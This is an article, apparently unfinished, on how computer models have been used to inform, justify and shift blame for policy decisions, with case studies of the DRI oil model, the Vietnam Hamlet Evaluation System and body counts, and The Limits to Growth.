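# Computer models as justification for policy, and the lessons for AI advisors

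## How a model can justify a decision

A policy model is a set of equations or rules, usually a computer program, that turns assumptions and data into an estimate of a decision's effects. Treasuries use models to estimate how much revenue a tax change would raise, health ministries to estimate how far an epidemic would spread, and banks to estimate how much money they could lose. Models can help people make decisions under uncertainty, and can also help them win support for decisions they have already made. Using a model to make a decision acceptable to others is called legitimation, whether or not the model shaped the decision.

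Governments, armies and banks have used computer models to justify decisions since at least the Vietnam War. Officials now also consult AI advisors, meaning AI systems whose summaries, assessments or recommendations contribute to a decision that a person or body formally makes. The newest use generative AI (such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT), which produces text or other content on request.

### An example: oil at $800 a barrel

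In 1979 analysts used the economic model of Data Resources, Inc. (DRI), a leading American forecasting firm, to test ways of ending US oil imports. Halving the country's oil consumption would have ended imports. According to Sterman's *A Skeptic's Guide to Computer Models* (1985), the model assumed that a 10 percent rise in the price of oil lowers demand by only 2 percent, even in the long run. Under that assumption, the price had to reach $800 a barrel to halve consumption.

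DRI's model was far larger, but one equation comes close to reproducing the result. Suppose that when the price goes from P₀ to P, demand changes by the factor (P/P₀)^(−e). Setting that factor to one half and solving for P gives:

P = P₀ × 2^(1/e)

The inputs are the current price, P₀, which anyone can look up, and the elasticity, e, which somebody has to estimate. Elasticity is roughly the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by one percent. It is a parameter, a number the modeler feeds into the model, like births per woman in a population model or infections per case in an epidemic model. The output, P, is the price at which people buy half as much oil. DRI's assumption corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.2.

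| Elasticity (e) | Price increase needed to halve demand | Price, starting from $25 a barrel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32 times | $800 |
| 0.3 | about 10 times | about $250 |
| 0.5 | 4 times | $100 |

The rows differ in only one parameter, but they lead to very different advice. A minister who sees $800 will drop the idea of a fuel tax and look at rationing, while one who sees $100 may think a steep tax is worth fighting for. An official who dislikes fuel taxes can get the $800 answer by setting the parameter to 0.2, and may never have to mention that choice.

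Each row is a scenario, a chosen set of assumptions for running the model. Each price is a projection, the result if those assumptions hold. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, so officials who quote a projection without its assumptions turn it into a forecast.

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs to see how far its outputs move, as the table does. Validation means checking whether a model is good enough for how people use it. Sterman thought a simple check would have caught DRI's problem, because at $800 a barrel the remaining half of the oil would have cost more than the gross national product. By 1985 economists agreed that demand responded to price much more than they had believed. Sterman also warned that econometric models, which fit equations to past data, often break down when a policy takes the economy outside the range of those data. This means a model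 that is adequate for forecasting next year's fuel sales can be useless for evaluating a plan to halve them.

### Informing, defending and taking the blame

A model informs a decision when its output can still change that decision. The US Treasury's Personal Income Tax Model routinely informed tax decisions in this way. It took a sample of 50,000 tax returns, adjusted them for expected changes in incomes and population, and applied a proposed tax rule. *Models, Facts, and the Policy Process* (King and Kraemer, 1992) reports nearly 1,500 runs in 1980, most of them requested by members of the administration or Congress. Politicians of every party tested their own bills on the model to avoid the embarrassment of proposing, for example, a tax that would cost more to administer than it raised.

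John Sterman, then at MIT's Sloan School of Management, named two less respectable uses of models in one sentence of his February 1985 guide. He wrote that people had often used models to defend choices they had already made, or "to provide a scapegoat when a forecast turns out wrong". He mentioned scapegoats only for bad forecasts, but the idea extends easily to bad decisions. Blame shifting means moving criticism for a decision from the person who made it to someone or something else, such as a model.

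A year later, Kraemer and King (1986) gave a fuller definition in *Computer-Based Models for Policy Making*. They distinguished policy use, a serious attempt to improve policymakers' information, from political use, which serves partisan ends. Their list of political uses includes delaying a decision, confusing it, showing only one side of an argument, and legitimating a decision "already made without the model's results", but it does not include scapegoating.

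The same model can both inform a policy and help defend it. During the 1978 debate on natural gas deregulation, the Department of Energy ran each version of President Carter's bill through a simulation to estimate its effects on prices, supply and demand. Sterman notes that the results also gave the administration arguments for its lobbying. It therefore makes more sense to apply the term "tool of legitimation" to a particular use of a model than to the model itself.

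### Why numbers carry authority

Some people defer to computers. Meadows recalls in *Computer Modeling* that a woman telephoned her group at MIT after hearing that they had a world model, and wanted to ask the model where to find her dog. Researchers now use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. But deference does not explain why institutions go to the trouble of producing numbers.

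In *Trust in Numbers*, first published in 1995, the historian Theodore Porter (2020) argues that institutions turn to quantification when outsiders distrust them. He traces the prestige of numbers to the needs of business and government, and questions the usual explanation that it comes from natural science. In an interview with Adam Florin (Porter and Florin, in *The Greatest Number*), he explains that doctors long had the standing to make exceptions, but accountants and public engineers often did not. Facing skeptical critics, the accountants and engineers tried to make their decisions "as automatic as possible", though many would have preferred to use their judgment.

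The history mostly fits. *In Numbers We Trust*, Jerome Ravetz's 1997 review of the book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes how the actuaries and accountants of Victorian England resisted standard methods for insurance accounts by insisting on their own skill. American agencies had no such protection. During the New Deal, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation fought each other with cost-benefit analyses, each suited to its agency's mandate, and the fights produced increasingly elaborate rules of calculation.

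King and Kraemer came across a similar contrast in 1977, when West German researchers asked them why American agencies routinely used policy models while a technically successful German model of student aid had drawn little enthusiasm. King and Kraemer concluded that Germany's central bank and statistics office had a technical authority that few people questioned, and that these institutions saw no reason to risk it in political fights.

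Porter thinks a rule or formula can be fair to applicants while also giving officials convenient cover. When a few welfare officials decide by their own sense of need, they may favor people like themselves, and a rule protects those they would overlook.

Christopher Hood argues in *The Blame Game* that the avoidance of blame shapes government at every level. According to a review by Boerbaitz, Hood describes three ways officials avoid blame. They can manage appearances, through spin or by keeping a low profile. They can rearrange who holds formal responsibility. They can also change how they work, for instance by following strict protocols. Officials can use models in all three ways: a minister can quote the output, an agency can hire an outside firm to produce it, and a department can require its staff to follow it, which leaves critics no personal choice by an official to attack.

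Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish anticipatory blame avoidance, which happens before anything has gone wrong, from reactive blame avoidance. Commissioning a model to back a risky decision may be anticipatory, while pointing to the model after a failure is reactive. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy write in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* that algorithms appeal to public decision-makers partly as a way to justify difficult decisions. But Hood has since argued that in a crisis officials may be blamed for failing to use their judgment.

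### Models as weapons in Washington

The German question led to a study from 1978 to 1981, in which Kraemer, King and their colleagues interviewed the builders and users of DRI's model and of two welfare models, TRIM and MATH, which simulated how changes in benefit rules would affect households. They found that agencies used models because the models were "effective weapons" in fights over policy, party credit and bureaucratic power. Before the study, they had expected to find that the Americans were better at putting models into service.

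An agency without a model was at a disadvantage, whatever the merits of its case. Jodie Allen, a deputy assistant secretary of labor, said that "some numbers beat no numbers every time." In 1976 the House Agriculture Committee built its own simple model of the Food Stamp program so that its members would not have to argue about whether MATH had a liberal bias. In 1981 the Reagan administration brought in a "supply-side" model from Claremont, California, to counter the established Keynesian ones, though economists on both sides soon discredited it. The Congressional Budget Office adopted the same welfare models as the Department of Health and Human Services so that it could check the department's figures.

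King and Kraemer did not consider any of this scandalous. They argued that a model forces its builders to write down their assumptions, and that when all sides have models, each can expose what the others left out. Meadows's experience offers some support. She reviewed a study that predicted no serious resource shortages for the United States, and noticed that its model had allocated 150 percent of the world's known copper to American consumption. She admits that she caught the error only because she was biased in the opposite direction.

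The argument is persuasive, but it holds only if every side can afford a model. The Congressional Budget Office reportedly spent over $1 million on DRI's services in 1980 alone. The researchers also chose to study models that had already succeeded, so we can learn little from their cases about models that misled people and then disappeared. Kraemer and King themselves found that politicians wanted single figures without ranges or qualifications, which leaves out much of what opponents would need to examine. *Misunderstanding Models in Environmental and Public Health Regulation* (2010) describes the same habit among US regulators, who too often treat models as "answer machines", which lets participants exploit the misunderstanding. The American Prospect (2023) also complained that economic models "frequently serve as political weapons".

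### Tests for telling informing from defending

Boerbaitz's main criticism of Hood is that motives are very hard to prove, because an official who sets up an advisory board may want better advice, protection, or both. Questions that documents can answer are more practical.

Dated minutes and model logs can often show whether a decision was made before the model was run. If it was, the run cannot have informed the decision, though it may have informed a later revision. An earlier run is weaker evidence that the model did inform the decision, because leaders often commit themselves privately long before they sign anything.

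**Would another output have changed it?** This matters most and is the hardest to establish. Good evidence would be a proposal that somebody dropped because of an earlier run, as happened with the Treasury's tax model. The same model also shows that a correct output may change nothing. It forecast that the Reagan tax cuts would reduce revenue, and leaders of both parties, competing to own tax reform, went ahead anyway. Nobody was using the forecast to defend the cuts; it had simply lost the argument. (King and Kraemer add that the reform was so large that people could reasonably doubt a model built on past behavior.)

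Whoever sets a model's assumptions may determine the answer before anyone runs it. In the 1970s the Federal Energy Administration wanted to evaluate, among other things, the country's vulnerability to a cutoff of imported oil. Sterman points out that its model treated economic growth as independent of energy prices and supplies, so in the model even a complete embargo would not have harmed the economy. Policymakers can also choose among scenarios after the model has been run. The Society for Cultural Anthropology's *A Journey into Model Land* observes that in climate policy they select the scenarios that best fit their own understanding of their field.

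**Did anyone publish the inconvenient runs?** Congress's Joint Economic Committee once had the General Accounting Office run the three leading commercial forecasting models without the adjustments that the firms' economists normally made. With a fixed money supply, DRI's model produced an interest rate of 34 percent after ten years, compared with 7 percent after DRI's adjustments. The adjustment was sensible, since 34 percent was absurd, but a client who saw only the 7 percent figure couldn't tell how much of it came from the model and how much from DRI's economists.

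No single answer is conclusive, and most real cases are not clear-cut. But if the decision was made before the model was run, the decision's sponsor chose the scenarios, and there is no record of unfavorable results, the model was very probably used to defend the decision.

### Who answers for the result

Using a model to justify a decision can separate responsibility, accountability and blame, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a minister rejects a fuel tax because of the $800 figure, and the figure turns out to be badly wrong. The minister is responsible because the decision was hers. She is accountable only if she must explain it to someone who can impose consequences, such as a parliament that can remove her. Blame is the criticism people actually make, and they may direct it at the economist who chose the elasticity, or at "the computer". Nobody can dismiss a computer program or vote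 it out of office, so if people blame only the computer, no one has answered for the decision.

A safeguard is a rule, body or practice meant to keep a model sound or to keep people answerable for its use. Validation examines the model, and sensitivity auditing also examines the interests and framing behind it. Another safeguard is a named owner, an identified official or executive who answers for the model and its use.

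Four questions apply to any case, from the Vietnam War to the AI tools of 2025 and 2026. What did the model compute? What did its output change? Which safeguards existed at the time? Who was accountable for the result, meaning they had to explain it to someone with the power to do something about it?

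## Systems analysis and the Hamlet Evaluation System in Vietnam

From 1967 to 1973, the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) recorded how much of South Vietnam's countryside the Saigon government controlled. Each month American officers graded the country's hamlets, computers in Saigon processed the grades, and Washington received a percentage of the population living in "secure" places. Officials quoted the results as evidence that the war was going well.

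The Hamlet Evaluation System came out of Robert McNamara's Pentagon, where systems analysis had already changed how the United States chose its weapons. The analysts had less influence over the war than critics have often implied by blaming systems analysis for Washington's misreading of it.

### Systems analysis in McNamara's Pentagon

Systems analysis means comparing different ways of reaching a goal by estimating, in numbers where possible, what each would cost and achieve. Schlesinger (1967) defined it similarly in *Systems Analysis and the Political Process*, written while he worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force. McNamara had used statistical methods to help revive the Ford Motor Company and brought the same approach to the Defense Department in 1961.

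Systems analysts used simple mathematics. Acquisition Talk's *Solving defense problems with Sophomore economics* (2019) quotes Clark Murdock explaining that they tried out alternative assumptions, using ideas such as marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), and did not usually compute a single best solution.

Nuclear forces are a good example. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the period, officials decided that American missiles and bombers would be sufficient if they could destroy 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. This standard was a judgment by the Secretary of Defense. Analysts could then use it to ask how much damage another hundred missiles would add, and whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

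Alain Enthoven, who ran the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office, recalled in *Oral History Transcript* (1968) that he had left RAND for the Pentagon because good studies "seemed to be ending up in the files". From 1965 he was an assistant secretary with real influence over programs and budgets, the main subject of *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), which he wrote with his colleague K. Wayne Smith. He also had some part in supplying the war, flying to Hawaii about once a month to check that bomb production was keeping up with demand.

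His office did not command troops or choose the strategy. Time's *Too Little McNamara?*, a review of the book, reports that the office's technical role kept it out of the major decisions on Vietnam, and that the Joint Chiefs of Staff dismissed the informal studies it offered. Enthoven and Smith wrote that no one "insisted on systematic efforts to understand, analyze or interpret the war."

Both men had an obvious reason to distance their office from a losing war, but other evidence fits their account. Enthoven told his interviewer in December 1968 that he had had only two real conversations with President Johnson, and the office's monthly report on the war opened with a notice that it was not an official publication. The office did have one direct link to the HES, having joined the CIA and the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, in hiring the contractor that designed the system.

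### From a hamlet to a national percentage

In October 1966 McNamara asked the CIA for a way to measure pacification, the effort to bring the countryside under the Saigon government. *Computing War Narratives* (Young 2017) points out that Americans never agreed on whether pacification meant controlling villagers or winning their loyalty. The CIA had a proposal ready within a week, and McNamara approved it immediately. *Sensing, Territory, Population* (Belcher) reports that a team of three then designed and programmed the Hamlet Evaluation System in two weeks.

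They wanted to replace narrative reports, which could run to hundreds of pages and which few commanders read. The new procedure had five steps:

1. The American advisor in each district graded every hamlet he could on 18 indicators, from E (worst) to A (best). There were three indicators in each of six categories.
2. He sent his worksheets to the province advisor, who reviewed them and passed them to Saigon.
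3. Clerks in Saigon punched one card for each of about 11,355 hamlets.
4. A Univac machine averaged each hamlet's 18 grades into one overall grade. Hamlets under Viet Cong control had a category of their own.
5. Staff added up the population in each grade. They counted people in A, B and C hamlets as relatively secure, and those in D and E hamlets as contested.

The national figure was therefore:

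secure share = (people in A, B and C hamlets ÷ total population) × 100

Take an invented hamlet of 1,700 people, with A worth 5 points, B 4, C 3, D 2 and E 1.

| Category | Grades | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong military activity | D, D, C | 7 |
| Viet Cong political activity | D, D, D | 6 |
| Friendly forces and defenses | C, D, D | 7 |
| Local government | C, C, D | 8 |
| Health, education and welfare | C, C, C | 9 |
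| Economic development | D, C, D | 7 |
| **Total** | | **44** |

The average is 44 ÷ 18, or 2.44. If the line between D and C falls at 2.5, the hamlet is rated D and its people are counted as contested.

Suppose the advisor reconsiders one economic indicator. On the worksheet, a D for economic programs meant "few basic programs started", while a C meant "Basic programs underway; people interested". If he decides that the villagers are interested, the total rises to 45 and the average to 2.5. The hamlet becomes a C, and all 1,700 people are counted as secure, although the nine security indicators are unchanged and still average a D on their own. In a country of about 17 million, this one change adds 0.01 of a percentage point to the national figure, and a thousand like it would add ten points.

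The example is deliberately borderline, but it shows a real weakness. "Secure" sounded like a statement about safety, but half of the grade came from schools, clinics, local officials and farm programs.

### What the advisors knew

The Army commissioned a study of the system's reliability in its first year. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, directed it through his company, the Simulmatics Corporation. Young doubts Pool's independence because Pool had worked on earlier Pentagon counterinsurgency projects in Vietnam.

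Pool, Fowler and colleagues began fieldwork for *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (1968) in August 1967. They interviewed advisors in 40 districts and sent Saigon University students to 28 of those districts to question 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials in 106 hamlets. Analysts then turned the answers into grades and compared them with the advisors' grades. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that two sets of grades rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

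| Compared with advisors' grades | Overall | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| The study's analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Villagers | 0.07 | not available | not available |

Pool and colleagues concluded that the HES was "basically sound" for the whole country and for areas as small as a district. That seems fair for security trends but generous for the overall grade. Advisors came within one letter of the villagers' grade in 68.9 percent of hamlets, but chance alone would have produced 66.8 percent. These numbers are hard to interpret because more than 80 percent of the sampled hamlets had a B or a C, and such a narrow range lowers correlations and makes accidental agreement common. The interviewers couldn't safely enter any hamlet graded E or held by the Viet Cong, so the study provides no evidence about grades there.

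Pool and colleagues also acknowledged that their comparison measured only reliability, meaning whether different observers agree, and that they had no independent record of pacification to check whether the observers were right.

Advisors relied mainly on their own observations and on what the Vietnamese district chief told them. Of the 40 advisors, 22 had no training in Vietnamese, and a third visited fewer than 60 percent of their hamlets. The monthly paperwork took one advisor 45 minutes and another 40 hours. Seventy percent had trouble fitting what they saw to the indicators, and some gave hamlets an E for health care because no traveling medical team had visited, even though there was a good government clinic five kilometers away.

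Advisors' knowledge of Vietnamese appeared to affect their ratings. Of the 16 advisors who knew some Vietnamese, 14 gave district averages close to the analysts', compared with 6 of the other 12. The sample is small, but the lack of language skills persisted. Crane (2012), reviewing *No Sure Victory*, Gregory Daddis's history of how the Army measured the war, notes that the HES depended on more than 250 district advisors, most of whom had poor language and cultural skills.

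### The percentages in public, before and after Tet

By the summer of 1967 pacification had become a major part of American strategy, and its managers needed to show results. Robert Komer, who ran the program, presented the HES to reporters that year. He praised the computer's flexibility, saying that his staff could query it about some 50 aspects of hamlet life and "get answers of any kind". Young writes that officials cited the system's statistics as evidence of progress, both to the public and at high levels of government.

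The secure share was about two thirds at the end of 1967. In late January 1968, the Viet Cong and the North Vietnamese army attacked cities and towns across South Vietnam in the Tet offensive. The share fell to about 60 percent but had passed its earlier level by the end of the year.

That drop seems small beside the political shock of the offensive. The HES recorded conditions in each hamlet over the previous month and had no indicator of the enemy's ability to gather forces and strike the cities. Washington could have learned very little about Tet from the share of the population rated secure, even if it was accurate, and it was a mistake to treat that share as a measure of who was winning.

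The longer trend is also hard to interpret. In *Viet Nam the Bases of Accommodation*, published in The Harvard Crimson, the political scientist Samuel Huntington wrote that the share of people more under government than Viet Cong control had risen in three years from a little over 40 percent to 60 percent or more. But each family that fled a contested hamlet for a government-held town became "secure" and raised the national percentage, even if the government had gained no ground. Belcher quotes Daddis's estimate that by 1967 American search-and-destroy missions and bombing had made about three million South Vietnamese homeless.

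Belcher believes that the monthly HES reports helped commanders adjust their operations, but Pool and colleagues found little sign of this in 1967. In three of the four military regions, headquarters staff typically assigned a captain or major to read the reports and used what he learned mainly for briefings. Some officers there distrusted the ratings, and others thought that computers were unsuited to this kind of war. At that stage, at least, the HES was used more to describe the war to superiors than to direct it. Young goes further and argues that the system mostly served to legitimize continued American involvement. This is plausible for the national percentage but harder to show for the detailed reports.

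### How pressure changed the grades

Pool and colleagues found no evidence that advisors were inflating their grades to please superiors. Only one of the 40 said that his superior's likely reaction affected his ratings. But this was the advisors' own testimony, and Pool and colleagues warned that declines might be going unreported. They recommended that no headquarters make an advisor justify a change of grade.

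Senior officials set targets for raising hamlets' grades in the Hamlet Evaluation System. In 1969, a congressional inquiry by John Tunney quoted an advisor who had downgraded four hamlets. He received cables from Saigon demanding a full explanation and spent the next couple of weeks supplying it. He said, "It may be a long time in hell before I downgrade another hamlet."

We can't tell from one advisor's story how common this was, but it does show how the bias could build up. Suppose that each month 100 hamlets improve from D to C and another 100 slip from C to D, so the true number of secure hamlets stays the same. If advisors invent no improvements but leave out half of the declines, the reported number rises by 50 each month. After a year it is 600 too high, about 5 percent of all hamlets.

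This weakens the usual defense of the HES. William Colby, who succeeded Komer, said that it was not "a precise thermometer" but gave a useful idea of differences over time and between places. Pool and colleagues likewise argued that steady optimism would not distort the trend, since it would raise every month's figure equally. That is true if the bias is constant, but pressure to report progress makes the bias grow, and its growth then appears as part of the trend.

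General Creighton Abrams, the American commander in Vietnam from 1968, told Colby that targets might have led some people to "look at the better side of things", and that the Saigon government's survival depended on the grades being true.

The designers tried to take the grade out of the advisor's hands. In the version known as HES-70, introduced in 1969, advisors answered more factual questions and a computer worked out the grade. The program list at ctrlall's *Hamlet Evaluation System (HES)* includes one called "Bayesian Score". A Bayesian score begins with the probability of each grade before anyone has looked at the hamlet, and revises it according to how likely the advisor's answers would be under that grade:

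P(grade given answers) ∝ P(grade) × P(answers given grade)

This made it harder for the advisor to aim for a particular letter grade, but he still chose the answers, and it did not improve his Vietnamese or give him more time in each hamlet. In 1972 a review committee still found an "extraordinary upgrading of hamlets", including the sudden improvement of places the enemy had held for years.

The data were good enough for some purposes. Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher later used them in *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* to study attacks on civilians. They found that insurgents killed selectively where they had strong but incomplete control, that American and South Vietnamese forces used indiscriminate violence mostly in areas the insurgents dominated, and that the most contested areas saw less of either. The data could support this research even if the national percentage was wrong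 or its rise was not real, because the research only required hamlets to be ranked roughly correctly by level of control.

### Body counts and the analysts' doubts

The other famous number of the war was the body count, the number of enemy dead that American and allied units reported. It mattered because General William Westmoreland, who commanded in Vietnam until 1968, hoped to reach a "crossover point" at which the enemy lost soldiers faster than it could replace them. Pentagon analysts did not believe these numbers, according to their own reports, although the standard story is that they did.

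From January 1967 the Systems Analysis office circulated a regular report on the war. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) reprints every article. The report's first issue estimated the enemy's average weekly losses during 1966. The office revised the estimate a month later, after an intelligence conference had rejected several of the multipliers used to calculate it.

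| Average weekly enemy losses, 1966 | January 1967 | February 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Killed (body count) | 1,070 | 1,070 |
| Died of wounds | 535 | 375 |
| Captured | 185 | 40 |
| Defectors and deserters | 490 | 245 |
| **Total** | **2,280** | **1,730** |

The body count is the same in both columns, but the total fell by 24 percent because the analysts assumed fewer deaths from wounds, counted only prisoners in camps, and stopped adding an unrecorded deserter for each recorded defector. A strategy that depended on comparing losses with replacements rested on such assumptions.

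The January article also reported that allied forces had greatly increased their operations and doubled armed helicopter flights between late 1965 and late 1966, but enemy losses had hardly changed. One explanation, also given in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* (Askonas, 2017), is that the enemy could limit its losses by choosing when to fight. If so, sending more troops would not bring the crossover point much closer.

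In November 1967 the office examined the body count. It noted that the enemy carried away many of its dead, and that units were under strong pressure to exaggerate when a battle looked bad. Westmoreland's headquarters had checked the 1966 count of 55,524 against 70 captured documents and got 58,000, which seemed to support the official figure. The analysts found that the headquarters had mistakenly treated every document as covering one month, when the average was about four. One unit of 596 men had lost 67 killed in six months, a monthly rate of 1.9 percent, but the headquarters had entered it as 11.2 percent. The corrected method gave about 44,000 deaths, a fifth below the official count.

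Askonas thinks the official totals were off by no more than 15 or 20 percent. He argues that the damage happened in the field, where commanders on tours of six to twelve months could raise a body count much faster than they could build up a local government. In one operation, the 9th Division under Major General Julian Ewell reported 10,899 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons. Officials working on pacification were furious, but Abrams promoted Ewell.

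Askonas also rejects the idea that headquarters looked at nothing else, because it tracked more than 180 measures. Daddis makes the same point in *Judging What's Vital*, published by History News Network. By his account, the HES alone produced about 90,000 pages a month, and the command put more effort into collecting data than analyzing them.

### The computer that predicted victory

A popular story, which the historian James Willbanks calls apocryphal, has Pentagon officials feeding everything they could count into a computer, asking when the United States would win in Vietnam, and learning that it already had. Nobody has produced the program or the printout. Nextgov's *The Computer That Predicted the U.S. Would Win the Vietnam War* traces two versions. In Willbanks's version, the year is 1967 and the reply is "You won in 1965." In Harry Summers's version, the incoming Nixon administration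 asks in 1969, and the victory came in 1964.

A real project resembled it. In October 1967 The Wall Street Journal reported that American strategists wanted a "victory index", a single statistic combining infiltration, casualties, recruiting, pacified hamlets and cleared roads. Intelligence officials had met in secret and failed to construct one, but had orders to keep trying.

### Who answered for the figures

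The Systems Analysis office circulated these doubts in its reports, sending about 350 copies of each to readers who included the White House staff, the State Department and the command in Saigon. It invited rebuttals and published corrections. The White House asked for four copies of each issue, and the State Department based a note to the Secretary on one article. In a November 1968 survey, 52 of 55 recipients called the report useful. Some readers complained that such wide circulation implied the Secretary of Defense's approval, although each report carried a notice on its first page that it did not necessarily reflect his views. The notice let the analysts write freely, and it also meant no senior official had to accept or answer what they wrote.

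It is much less clear that the doubts reached Johnson with any force. At a 1967 lunch with Enthoven and several other officials, Johnson asked why intellectuals were so hostile to him. Enthoven replied that the problem was mainly Vietnam and then, by his own account, advised the president to explain the war better to the public.

The Nixon White House was more skeptical. Hunt writes in *New Directions* that it found the HES results vague and knew that people distrusted claims based on them. The system kept running until 1973. By the end of the war, policymakers and defense leaders had dismissed the whole effort to measure progress as useless, according to Mushen and Schroden's *Are We Winning?* (2014).

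Komer and then Colby were in charge of the HES, and both defended it openly. Congress examined it through Tunney's inquiry. But no senior official seems to have lost a post because the percentages misled anyone, and Colby later directed the CIA. The clearest case of someone having to explain a figure to people with power over him is the district advisor who lowered four grades.

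## The Limits to Growth and the IIASA energy study

In July 1970, Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built a computer model of the world. The model led to *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which sold 10 million copies and warned that unchecked growth would end in collapse within a century. In 1981, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), an East-West research institute near Vienna, published *Energy in a Finite World*, a much larger study that called for a great expansion of nuclear power.

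Critics accused both teams of building their conclusions into their models and then presenting them as results. The accusation has some merit for *The Limits to Growth* and a great deal for the IIASA energy study.

### Stocks, flows and feedback

Forrester, like many of McNamara's analysts, came from defense work. In the early 1950s he helped conceive SAGE, a computer system that used radar data to guide fighter aircraft toward Soviet bombers (Edwards 2000, *The World in a Machine*). He later applied the engineering idea of feedback to factories and then to cities, and called the method system dynamics. In June 1970 he attended a meeting of the Club of Rome, a private group of industrialists, officials and scientists who worried about the effects of economic growth. He sketched a world model on the flight home (Hayes 2012, *Computation and the Human Predicament*).

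The Club then commissioned a larger version. The Volkswagen Foundation paid $250,000, and an international team of 17 under Forrester's colleague Dennis Meadows spent 18 months turning his model, World2, into World3, according to Hecox (1976), in *Limits to Growth Revisited*. (World3 was the model that the caller with the missing dog hoped to consult.)

World3 has five sectors: population, agriculture, industry, nonrenewable resources and pollution. Each contains stocks, which are amounts of something, and flows, which add to a stock or drain it. Births add to the population and deaths reduce it. Investment adds factories, and wear and tear removes them. The stock of nonrenewable resources has an outflow but no inflow, so it can only shrink. The computer updates every stock in the same way:

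stock now = stock before + time step × (inflow − outflow)

A feedback loop exists when a stock affects its own flows. Factories produce goods, some of which are used to build more factories, so this loop reinforces growth. Other loops restrain growth, such as when industrial pollution damages farmland, which causes food shortages and more deaths.

Hayes counted about 150 equations, of which only 12 update stocks and 21 set flows. The rest carry information between sectors, and he thinks most of the difficulty is in them. Health services, for instance, take about a dozen steps to affect the death rate. The equations also need more than 400 numbers, which the modelers had to estimate from evidence or supply by judgment.

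### From growth to collapse

An invented economy with two stocks shows how a reinforcing loop can end in collapse. It begins with 50 factories and 1,000 units of ore. While ore is plentiful, each factory builds one new factory per decade out of one unit of ore, and 40 percent of factories wear out. As the ore runs down it gets harder to mine, so construction slows:

new factories = existing factories × (ore left ÷ 1,000)

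| Decade | Factories | Ore left | New factories built that decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 2 | 124 | 874 | 108 |
| 4 | 250 | 626 | 156 |
| 6 | 327 | 326 | 107 |
| 8 | 248 | 153 | 38 |

Construction peaks in decade 4, but the number of factories keeps rising until decade 6 because more are still opening than wearing out. By then the remaining ore can't sustain them all and their number falls, a pattern called overshoot and collapse. Starting with twice as much ore delays the peak by only two decades, since a larger economy uses up the extra ore faster.

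In World3 the same mechanism also reduces food and population. The model's standard run covers 1900 to 2100 and uses the modelers' best estimates. Resources run out by the middle of the 21st century, and industry, food and population then fall steeply. When the team doubled the initial resources, industry grew further, pollution got out of control, and the collapse was worse.

### What the authors claimed and the public heard

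Forrester acknowledged that World2 covered only the broad features of the world and left out changes in human values. He also wrote that he trusted it more than any alternative he had, so "this is the model I should use for recommending actions". He challenged anyone with a better model to publish it in equal detail. The MIT group went further in its policy advice. According to Edwards, it held that only sweeping, long-term global planning, with the help of computer models, could prevent collapse.

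Newspapers were reporting on the study well before The Limits to Growth came out. In July 1971 the Denver Post ran the headline "Computer Warns of World Pollution Fight Errors". Potomac Associates, the new research organization that held the publishing rights, hired a public relations firm, and the Xerox Corporation paid for a launch with 250 guests at the Smithsonian Institution on March 2, 1972. The journal Science called the campaign a "Hard Sell for a Computer View of Doomsday". Attributing the warning to a computer made it sound less like the opinion of the 17 people who had chosen the model's several hundred numbers.

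*The Limits to Growth* set an agenda but did not settle any particular policy. It made global models a normal way to argue about the future, and Club of Rome ideas later influenced Chinese population policy through the missile scientist Song Jian.

### What the critics tested

Two early attacks came from a University of Sussex research group, in *Models of Doom* (1973), and from William Nordhaus, then a young economist at Yale. Nordhaus's article, subtitled "Measurement Without Data", reviewed Forrester's World2, not World3. Cassen and Cointe (2022), in *From The Limits to Growth to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Pathways*, agree that even World3's data were sparse and imperfect.

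Nordhaus and the Sussex researchers both objected mainly that the models had no prices and no way to replace a scarce material with a common one. Nordhaus wrote that Forrester had treated humanity as "a population of insentient beings". The Sussex researchers showed that the models typically produced overshoot and collapse because of how they represented capital.

They and Nordhaus also ran sensitivity analyses, and found that small changes in the rate of technical progress could change the models' behavior and even prevent the collapse. Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a resource would last S years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate r. It then runs out after T years:

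T = ln(1 + r × S) ÷ r

A resource that would last 250 years at today's rate of use runs out in 90 years if output grows by 3 percent a year and technology cuts the amount needed per unit of output by 1 percent a year, because use then grows by about 2 percent a year. If technology cuts that amount by 4 percent a year instead, use shrinks by about 1 percent a year and the resource never runs out, because all future use adds up to only 100 years' worth at today's rate. The forecast therefore depends on whether savings outpace growth for a century, which no data available in 1972 could settle.

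Meadows's team replied that it had included technologies that already worked but left out those that were not yet feasible, because it did not want to stake society's future on inventions whose side effects nobody could assess. This precaution is reasonable, but it is a judgment about which risks to accept rather than a result from the computer model.

Wendy Allen examined two modified versions of the world model in a paper for RAND, and accepted neither Forrester's nor Meadows's case for using it in policy. Allen (1975), in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, concluded that they overstated its fitness and that such models needed a great deal more research. (RAND's papers of this kind were their authors' own work and went through less review than its reports.)

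Hayes translated the program line by line in 2012, but this did not increase his confidence in its predictions. The model treats coal, iron and diamonds as one resource, and its builders did no statistical analysis of its errors. He also repeats the opposite complaint, that nobody needs 150 equations to show that exponential growth must end. The two-stock economy above shows this with far fewer equations.

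### Comparing the model with later data

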